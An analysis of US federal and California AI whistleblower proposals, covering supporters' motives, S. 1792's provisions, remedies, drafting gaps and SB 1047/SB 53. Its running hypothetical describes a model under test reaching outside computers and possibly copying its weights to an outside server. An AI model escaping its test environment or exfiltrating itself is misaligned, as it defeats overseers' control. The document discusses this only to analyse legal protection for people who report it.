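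Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the House with the Democrat Ted Lieu. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Grassley's office, Obernolte said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities was "a matter of national security" as well as workplace fairness. The bill covers reports of weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a developer's algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board concerned the same danger. A legislator could want to protect an employee like him because of competition with China, without believing that an AI system might escape human control.

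Some Republican support probably also comes from distrust of large technology companies. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Senate cosponsor of the bill, has long criticised them, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another cosponsor, has campaigned for rules to protect children online. The bill's announcement quoted neither senator, so this is an inference from their other work.

Republican supporters of the bill have not agreed on how much further AI legislation should go. In September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That same week, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Republican Speaker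 of the House had just said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers also disagreed widely within each party.

### AI safety advocates and critics of present harms

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want dangers disclosed before they cause harm. Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Praises AI Whistleblowers While Calling for Stronger Protections and Regulation*, described whistleblowers and investigative journalists as a check on a "reckless race to the bottom" among large technology companies. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that a company that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and that its employees can see when it does.

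Two AI safety groups made similar points when Grassley introduced his bill. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the federal government needed accurate information about AI's dangers to public health and safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the bill a "safety valve" that would bring national security concerns to regulators before they caused preventable harm. Kokotajlo had already acted on this belief, risking about $2 million in equity, according to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*.

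Critics of present harms are thinking of a different employee, one who reports problems with a product already in use. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a Microsoft software engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that Copilot Designer, an image generator, was producing graphic and violent content alongside images of children. He had repeatedly asked for warnings and restrictions, but Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes another present harm, chatbots that agree with users' delusions and may contribute to mental health crises.

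In cases like these, the harm has already begun, but a late report can still support an enforcement action or force a change to the product. For someone who fears a single irreversible disaster, a report that arrives afterward is nearly worthless. AI safety advocates therefore have more reason to insist on protection for warnings about what a model might do, while critics of present harms can achieve a good deal with protection for reports of harm that has already occurred.

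Both camps still want to protect people who report dangers that break no law. The 22 groups that wrote to the Senate in 2025 included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety, as well as the National Consumers League, the Center for Humane Technology and the National Decency Coalition. They wrote that employees had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Their examples included powerful models released without proper safeguards and data on digital harms to young people.

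The bill would serve some of these critics better than others. It protects employees who report a failure to respond to dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and the image generator and the chatbots could plausibly count as such dangers. A hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly is a less obvious danger to public safety, so an employee who reported one would probably have to rely on the bill's separate protection for reporting violations of federal law.

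### Whistleblower organisations

Organisations that support whistleblowers do not need a view about AI to support these protections. They have sought similar ones in one industry after another, and AI is the latest. An article in the National Law Review argues that an AI law should copy the procedures of the Taxpayer First Act, a recent law protecting people who report tax violations. Those procedures include the right to take a retaliation case to federal court and have a jury decide it. According to the article, such laws passed Congress unanimously or without controversy, so advocates can present one for AI as a routine extension of settled law.

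Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition endorsed Grassley's bill, saying that insiders needed protection so they could best protect investors and ensure proper safety protocols. Fraud against investors would be a reason to protect AI employees even if every model were safe. Some of these supporters also have a professional interest in the outcome. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and praised the bill as a "turning point", is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and a new statute would create new cases. He would probably favour such a law for almost any industry, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

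### People who oppose most AI rules

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and later worked in the White House, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, both before and after the governor vetoed it. But they agreed that its whistleblower provisions were "reasonably close to the ideal" and recommended them as a starting point because they protected employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks.

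Whistleblower protection was one of four measures in the proposal. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted developers to tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and to publish their reasons for believing a model would not cause a catastrophe. Nobody would have to approve these explanations before a release. Ball and Kokotajlo said the measures could take effect through either legislation or voluntary commitments, so Ball was not necessarily asking for new regulation.

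Ball and Kokotajlo's reasoning explains why someone who distrusts AI regulation might support disclosure. Leading companies now rarely publish their most advanced research, so the public and even many experts don't know what these companies are building. The two warned that a misinformed public might pass "clueless laws" that do harm, or that the country might do nothing when it should act. A free-market supporter can worry mainly about bad laws and an AI safety advocate mainly about inaction, but both would want more information.

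Supporters also cite Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold listed him with Ball among "libertarian-minded commentators" who had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as California's SB 53. This is weaker evidence than Ball's own proposal because it is a second-hand report by people who favour such laws, and it concerns an earlier version of the state bill. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, opponents of SB 53 strongly objected to early drafts of its whistleblower protections, and legislators changed the bill considerably before it became law.

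Bullock and Arnold also mention Obernolte because he led the push in 2025 for a proposal to override state AI laws. He is better described as wanting Congress to set the rules instead of the states than as opposing all regulation of AI. In July 2026 he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of AI developers and allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

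### Which reasons do the camps share?

The most widely shared reason is that employees know things the government does not. Grassley said whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and cosponsor, said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers and the public did. Green-Lowe, Ball and Kokotajlo made versions of the same argument, which they can share without agreeing on what employees will reveal.

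Several camps also dislike agreements that silence employees. Grassley sees them as obstructing Congress and free speech, and Warren and Trahan objected that employees had to choose between their financial future and speaking out. These objections are close enough to count as the same reason, although Grassley would probably object just as strongly to an NDA at a federal agency.

Obernolte and several AI safety and technology policy groups all cite national security. Gandhi and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, both mentioned it when they endorsed the bill. But supporters write endorsements to persuade, so they may have chosen this reason partly because it appeals to Republicans. Obernolte and Gandhi may also mean different things by it. Obernolte spoke of security vulnerabilities, which suggests hackers and spies, while Gandhi described AI systems that were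 becoming "more powerful and autonomous".

Progressives and free-market supporters back these protections for mostly different reasons. Warren and Trahan wanted information to decide whether the federal government should intervene. Luskin wants regulation to establish standards of transparency and accountability, and expects whistleblower protections to become even more important if the federal government and the states deregulate. Ball, by contrast, is concerned about badly informed laws. If a disclosure revealed a serious problem, Warren would probably want new rules for the industry, while Ball might look for a much narrower response.

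They also disagree about whether protections should take the place of other rules. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* criticises lawmakers for empowering whistleblowers "rather than regulating the technology itself". Someone who opposes most regulation could see that as a point in the bill's favour. For someone like Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, protecting employees could only be a small part of an adequate response.

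These differences start to matter when Congress combines the protections with other measures. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues note that it includes whistleblower protections, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would also override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. A single national framework is a large part of the attraction for Obernolte. But a coalition of whistleblower groups had already opposed such an exchange. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they strongly supported Grassley's bill but said that Congress must never trade whistleblower protections for the preemption of state laws.

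### The argument from information

Supporters often claim that the protections make sense whatever one thinks about the risks of AI. Bullock and Arnold say this most directly, writing that the bill serves a valuable purpose "however concerned or unconcerned one may be" about AI's dangers. They argue that the law would cost developers very little and that the information disclosed would be useful to everyone.

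Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill imposes no affirmative duties on developers. It does not prescribe how they should design or test a model, and it does not delay releases. A company complies by not punishing people who make protected reports. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold call such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". They expect whistleblowers to remain useful even if the government later gets better sources of information, as whistleblowers have in the heavily regulated securities industry.

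The claim about delay is correct for the bill by itself. But the FRONTIER Act would give an agency the power to delay a model, and a whistleblower's report could then lead it to do so. Protecting whistleblowers would become more valuable, because the government could act on a correct warning, but it could also do more harm, because a mistaken warning might hold up a safe product.

However, disclosures can correct optimists much more directly than pessimists, because employees report dangers and have no reason to tell a federal agency that a model is safe. Pessimists mostly have to learn from the absence of reports, which is reassuring only if employees feel free to speak. Outsiders could therefore infer very little from the absence of reports at OpenAI before May 2024.

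An example with invented numbers shows how protection would change this. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious defect. If the defect exists, there is a 30% chance that an employee will report it without legal protection and a 50% chance with it. Suppose also that there are no false reports. If no report arrives, the pessimist should lower her estimate to about 7.2% without protection and 5.3% with it. Protection makes the absence of a report more informative, but she would still be far more worried than someone who started at 0.1%.

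There is also a practical difficulty, because Grassley's bill protects reports to the government and inside the company, but not to the press. Officials or managers would be the first to learn from a report, and outside optimists and pessimists might never hear of it. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to be better informed, which is why three of their four measures involved publication. Whistleblower protection can help the public only indirectly, for instance if Congress holds a hearing or an agency takes action.

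### An invented calculation

A simple calculation can test whether people with very different estimates of AI risk should really support the same law. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a hidden defect in an AI system would do $1 billion of harm, that legal protection raises the chance of a timely report by 20 percentage points, and that a timely report always prevents the harm. If *p* is the chance that such a defect arises in a given year, the expected yearly benefit is

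*p* × 0.20 × $1 billion = *p* × $200 million.

Suppose also that the protection costs $1 million a year, counting legal expenses, mistaken reports and everything else.

| Yearly chance of the defect | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $19 million |
| 1% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 0.5% | $1 million | $0 |
| 0.1% | $200,000 | −$800,000 |

The break-even chance is 0.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support the law strongly, and someone who puts it at 1% should still support it. But someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it, because she would be paying $1 million a year for an expected benefit of $200,000. So on these numbers, it isn't true that everyone should support the law whatever they think of the risk.

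The break-even chance depends on the assumptions. If only half of timely reports led anyone to prevent the harm, perhaps because the agency that received them had no power to act, it would double to 1%. If the defect would do $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, it would fall to 0.05%, and even the sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% should support the law. Many people who worry about catastrophe have much larger losses in mind, so they can favour protection even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

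The increase of 20 percentage points is the hardest number to defend. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and their findings suggest that whistleblower programmes work better when they provide protections. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size, because case studies of people who spoke up cannot show how many others stayed silent, or how many of those would have spoken with legal protection.

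The sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and the harm at $1 billion could still support the law if it cost less than her expected benefit of $200,000 a year. Bullock and Arnold think it highly unlikely that the law could significantly hinder innovation, and a ban on retaliation looks cheap compared with mandatory audits or licences. But they do not estimate the cost, which would have to include any harm from leaked trade secrets or from companies telling their safety staff less, which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI feared.

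She could also support it for reasons unrelated to hidden defects. If the protection exposed at least $800,000 a year of fraud, theft of technology or other ordinary misconduct, she would break even at the original cost of $1 million. If the cost were $500,000, $300,000 of such benefits would be enough. Bullock and Arnold rely on this kind of benefit when they recommend the bill to people unconcerned about AI's dangers as uniform protection for reports of lawbreaking and security vulnerabilities.

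However, California's general statute and federal securities law already protect some of these reports, so a sceptic should credit the bill only with reports that would not have been made without it. People with very different estimates of AI risk can therefore agree on the protections only if the protections impose little burden or expose enough ordinary misconduct that existing law would miss.

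## What would the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act do?

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain problems with AI to the government or inside the company. The bill divides these problems into "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". The remedies are the same for both, but a report about security would qualify for protection more easily.

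### What people could report

An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that might let someone else obtain "emerging artificial intelligence technology", by theft or other means. The definition includes acquisition by foreign entities, which addresses the concerns of supporters like Obernolte who focus mainly on national security. "Emerging" technology means a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art when the lapse occurs. An engineer who finds that hundreds of colleagues can copy the weights of her company's newest model could report it even if nobody had copied them and no law required better protection. Her case would be weaker if the weights belonged to a two-year-old model, because the company could argue that the model had fallen behind the state of the art.

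The term "AI violation" covers any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. That law need not mention AI, so lying to investors about a model's safety would count. The term also covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This provision addresses fears of accidents, misuse or loss of control, and it fills the main gap in California's general statute because the danger need not involve a broken law. The words "may pose" also allow employees to warn of a danger before anyone is harmed.

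In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill's drafting, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write that courts have interpreted the civil-service standard of a substantial and specific danger for three decades and have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. California's 2025 law sets a much higher threshold for dangers.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it would protect reports of "significant dangers, security failures, or breaches of the law". That is accurate, but the bill sets a stricter test for dangers than for security failures. An employee who reports weak security only needs to reasonably believe that there is a lapse that could let someone take an advanced system. An employee who reports a danger must reasonably believe that it is substantial and specific, and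 also that somebody failed to deal with it properly.

### Who would be covered

The bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former. It does not cover job applicants or volunteers.

The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, with no minimum size or revenue. This covers more people than the workers at AI companies whom Legal 500 describes. A hospital employee who reported that an AI diagnostic tool was missing cancers could qualify as easily as a researcher at OpenAI. The definition of AI is also broad, though the drafters tried to exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. The bill could therefore help critics of present harms, many of which occur at companies that buy AI rather than build it.

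### From the report to the remedy

The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to her supervisor or to anyone working for the company who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. A company might argue that an outside director does not "work for" it, which could have been a problem for Aschenbrenner, who sent his security memo to OpenAI's board. People who testify or assist in government investigations based on the reported information would be protected too. Reports to journalists or the public would not be.

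The Act would bar an employer from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a whistleblower because of her report, or discriminating against her "in any other manner" in the terms of her employment. The ban also covers "post-employment" terms, so a former OpenAI employee could invoke it if the company excluded him from a share sale because he had gone to Congress.

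An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, which gives workers 90 days from the retaliation to file. Workplace-safety law allows only 30 days, but 90 is still short for someone who has just lost her job and needs to find a lawyer.

If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, she may sue in federal court, where either side may have a jury trial. This spares whistleblowers the long delays common in administrative cases, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But if the department rules against her within the 180 days, the bill does not let her start a new case before a jury.

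The bill sets separate deadlines for the lawsuit, which commentators have described differently. Legal 500 mentions a six-year period. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts. It also bars any lawsuit after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean that the later of the two dates applies, but the bill doesn't contain those words. Read literally, each limit applies separately, so an employee who knew immediately why she lost her job would have three years to sue. The drafters probably did mean the later date, though, because otherwise the six-year limit would always expire first and the ten-year limit would be pointless. In practice, the 90-day deadline matters much more, because an employee who misses it will usually have no complaint to take to court.

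The bill also takes its burdens of proof from the aviation law, so a worker need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The bill expressly applies these burdens only to complaints at the Labor Department, though a court would probably use them too, since the lawsuit continues the same claim. But an employer could argue that the bill's ban on punishment "because of" a report requires the stricter "but for" test in court. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

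An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other harm, including her legal costs. The department or the court may add any other appropriate remedy. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot make her go through arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief.

### Applying the bill to the engineer

If the bill had been law when the frontier developer fired the engineer, she would have counted as an employee and her dismissal would clearly have counted as retaliation. She had told her manager, and then a federal agency, that a model under test could reach outside computers. Her manager is a permitted recipient of such a report, and so is the agency if it regulates or enforces the law. If she had gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that develops voluntary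 standards, the company could have argued that CAISI does neither. She could have avoided that argument by going to a member of Congress.

Her report does not obviously describe a security vulnerability, because it concerns a model that can get out of its test environment rather than a person who can break in and take the model. The definition would fit if intruders could use the same opening, or if the model could copy its weights to an outside server where someone else could take them. She also knows of no federal law that the company broke.

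She would therefore have to rely on the words about danger and show that she reasonably believed two things:

1. The danger was substantial and specific. A test log of the model contacting an outside server would support this. A general belief that future models might escape human control probably wouldn't.
2. The company had failed to respond appropriately. She would need evidence of what it did once it knew, such as an unanswered email or a decision to continue the test with the same safeguards.

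The second point could depend on the order of events. If the company fired her the day after she told her manager, it could argue that it had not yet had time to respond, so she had reported a danger but not a failure to address it. She could answer that starting the test without adequate safeguards was already a failure. Her later report to the agency would be easier to defend if the manager had done nothing in the meantime. If the company had installed a weak filter, she would have to explain why a reasonable engineer would consider it inadequate.

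She would then have to connect the report to her dismissal. It would help if the company fired her within weeks and the people who made the decision knew about her report. The company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for instance because it had already decided to close her team when she spoke up. It could also win if she filed her complaint too late, for instance on the hundredth day.

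If she won, the calculation would begin with her salary of $300,000, or $25,000 a month. For 14 months out of work:

14 × $25,000 = $350,000 in back pay

2 × $350,000 = $700,000 in double back pay

She would also receive interest, legal costs and compensation for other harm if she won, but nothing if she lost. If the department did not decide her case, she would have to wait at least six months before she could take it to a jury.

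### Criticisms of the drafting

Most published criticism of the bill's wording is that it protects too little. Charlie Bullock said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that, at worst, it did not go far enough. Gantt thinks it safeguards employers' legitimate interests while protecting more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's law.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" have drawn the most detailed objection. Gitau and colleagues call them unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove them, so that reporting a substantial and specific danger would be enough. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that an employer could cite a cosmetic fix as a defence. The first of these arguments is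 somewhat overstated, because the bill only requires a reasonable belief in both. The other two are strong. Congress may have wanted to keep employees from going to the government over dangers that a company is already handling well, but such a company has no good reason to fire the person who reported them.

The bill also covers only violations of federal law, while states have written most of the rules made specifically for AI developers. A researcher who told a regulator that her company was breaking California's AI safety law would need a state statute to protect her, unless the violation also created a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and to reports made to state regulators and attorneys general. Luskin wants the bill to cover companies that ignore their own safety procedures, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing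 of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. Under the present text, an employee who reported such a case would be protected only if rushing the tests broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

The federal bill bans punishment for an act the employee has already "done", so it seems not to protect workers punished for refusing to take part in an illegal act or because their employer suspected they were about to report. California's general statute protects both groups. The federal bill also does not clearly protect a colleague who helps someone prepare a report before any investigation has started. Gitau and colleagues propose adding protections for refusals and for this kind of help, which federal civil servants already have.

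They also want the law to presume retaliation automatically when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California's does. This would probably help the engineer only a little if the company fired her quickly, because the timing would already be evidence that her report contributed to the decision.

Employees whose visas depend on their jobs may have to leave the country if they lose them. If the engineer were on such a visa, she could have to leave during the 14 months before she won $700,000. Gitau and colleagues suggest granting such workers permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. The permission would have to begin when the worker files the complaint, so that she doesn't have to leave before the case is decided.

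The bill sets no fines for retaliation, only payments to the employee. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, a $700,000 payment is about 0.014% of revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for the same company, and criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate. Such penalties would deter companies far more than double back pay. But they would also weaken the argument that the bill imposes almost no burden, which is much of its appeal to opponents of AI regulation.

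The Act would not reward whistleblowers for their information. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers rewards when it sets overall standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and possibly share in the money the government recovers. That law could help an employee whose company had defrauded the government about its AI, but not the engineer, whose report involved no fraud.

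### The other federal proposals

Grassley and Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill on 24 June 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. The amendment's advantage over S. 1792 is that it is attached to legislation Congress has to pass.

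The Great American AI Act differs much more. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced their draft when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared in June. The table compares S. 1792 with the draft as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
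| Breaches of law | Any federal law, if connected with AI | Federal AI law |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if the response was inadequate | Not mentioned |
| Security lapses that break no law | Yes, for state-of-the-art systems | Not mentioned |
| Duty to follow a published safety plan | None | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |

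On this account, the draft's whistleblower section is much narrower than S. 1792, because it protects only reports of violations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as making leading state whistleblower laws nationwide standards. That seems to overstate the draft's protections, since some state laws protect reports of dangers that break no law.

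But the draft would also create new duties, which would give employees more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including when they use models internally. They would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the engineer's company had promised in its plan to isolate models under test and then failed to do so, she could report that as a violation of federal law. This would address much of Luskin's criticism. If the plan did not mention isolation, the draft might leave her unprotected, and she would be better off under S. 1792.

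Employees would therefore gain most if Congress passed both. S. 1792 would protect reports of any federal violation connected with AI, including breaches of the draft's new duties. It would also cover violations of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, so an employee could report a company that evaded an audit required by that act. But if S. 1792 did not also mention dangers, employees who reported one would be protected only if Congress had foreseen it and written a rule about it.

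### Three remaining gaps

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues identified three gaps in the federal proposals, discussing S. 1792, the defence amendment and the Great American AI Act together. Three members of the group also worked on the July analysis by Gitau and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

S. 1792 would prevent a company from using an NDA to defeat an employee's claim after she made a protected report, but the company could still ask her to sign one so broad that it deterred her from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. They want Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose such an agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024,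 including one with an $18 million penalty, but Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that companies still write these agreements.

None of the three proposals closes this gap. The amendment largely copies the bill, and Trahan's summary of the draft mentions no ban on such agreements. Congress would have to both ban them and give an agency the power to enforce the ban, because an employee who stays silent suffers no retaliation and so has no grounds for a complaint to the Labor Department.

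Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows why this omission matters. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign an agreement, not because he had reported anything to the government. S. 1792 would have let him sign and still go to Congress, but it would probably not have protected his equity when he refused to sign. Even a ban modelled on the SEC's rule might not have protected it, because OpenAI could have allowed reports to the government while still forbidding public criticism.

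Outside researchers do much of the testing of advanced models. Some work for independent evaluation organisations, some are academics whom the developer invites to test a model without pay, and others examine public products on their own initiative. A developer that dislikes their findings can close their accounts. S. 1792 would not prevent this when the developer does not pay the researcher, because an "employer" under the bill must pay the person for work.

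The bill gives researchers at evaluation organisations some protection. If a researcher told a regulator about a dangerous model and her organisation fired her to keep the developer happy, she could bring a claim against the organisation. But she would have no claim against the developer if it cut off her access. The bill also would not clearly protect her for warning the developer directly, since it covers internal reports only at her own employer.

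Congress has had to fix a similar problem before. The Labor Department's narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley was one of the senators who objected, and Congress amended the law in 2010. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AI bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover evaluation organisations and invited testers, but not researchers who probe a public chatbot without the company's permission. The amendment reportedly covers contractors, but this does not help unpaid testers. The Great American AI Act covers only employees and contractors, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

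**Equity.** S. 1792 does not mention equity, which makes up much of the pay at leading developers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median total pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If the fired engineer had earned that much, including $300,000 in salary, her total pay over 14 months would have been about $650,000. Doubling that would give her about $1.3 million, compared with $700,000 if only her salary were doubled.

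She might not get the larger sum. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover lost vested equity, and may let them count unvested equity in back pay or other damages. But courts have often treated the value of equity as speculative, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Engineers at a listed company could at least point to a share price, which employees of a private company cannot do.

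Judging by Sayidali and colleagues' account, the amendment is no clearer, and Trahan's summary of the draft lists double back pay but doesn't mention equity. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would include equity in the definition of back pay. The first change would protect shares the engineer already owned, and the second would compensate her for shares she would have earned if the company had kept her.

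## What do the state laws protect?

Congress has not passed any of these proposals, so the fired engineer has to rely on state law and older federal statutes. California's law matters most because so many AI developers are based there. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed whistleblower protections written for AI workers, and in 2025 he signed a narrower set in SB 53. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect some warnings SB 53 leaves out.

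### The vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Ball and Kokotajlo recommended the whistleblower provisions in the first, SB 1047, as a starting point, though they disagreed about the rest of the bill.

*SB 1047* would have barred a developer from silencing or punishing an employee who told the state's attorney general or Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the bill's safety rules. It would also have protected an employee who reported an AI model that she had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model did not have to be one of the large ones that the rest of the bill regulated.

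The provisions covered all of a developer's employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess, manage or address the risk of critical harm. A freelance red-teamer would have qualified, as would an academic who advised the company without pay, whom the federal bill would leave out.

Developers would have had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, open to their contractors' staff, and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. Employees could have used it to report that a developer had broken any law or had failed to tell them about known risks. The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed, if that served the public interest.

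However, the bill's ban on retaliation named only those two state offices as recipients of reports. The engineer told her manager and a federal agency, so she would have had a weak claim under the ban unless she had also told one of the state offices.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Broad-Cavanagh, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*). *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes much of his veto message. He objected that the bill regulated only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He does not criticise the whistleblower provisions in any of the quoted passages, so they seem to have failed because of his objections to other parts of the bill.

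### The expert group's advice

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, drew on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns to create doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company described such projections as speculative. The group thought AI developers likewise know the most about the risks of their own models.

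The group observed that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of legal violations. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a risk without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that legislators "may consider" protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. LawAI had already warned that a new AI law would probably be redundant with California's general statute, section 1102.5, unless it added something like protection for reports of dangers.

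The group was less clear about contractors. It called their coverage a "central question" and wrote that including them might improve accountability but would cost more, since developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rejected this reasoning in its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* and said it put California far behind best practice elsewhere.

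The experts described both the benefits and the drawbacks of protecting contractors and other third parties, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted. Legislators could therefore cite the experts' report to support either including or excluding these groups. San Francisco Public Press overstated the experts' position when it later reported that they had recommended the protections.

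### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. According to San Francisco Public Press, early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September, just before the final votes, removed protection for most of these people.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors from SB 53 among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, and noted that outside red-teamers and auditors would no longer be protected. The final law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors described in almost the same words.

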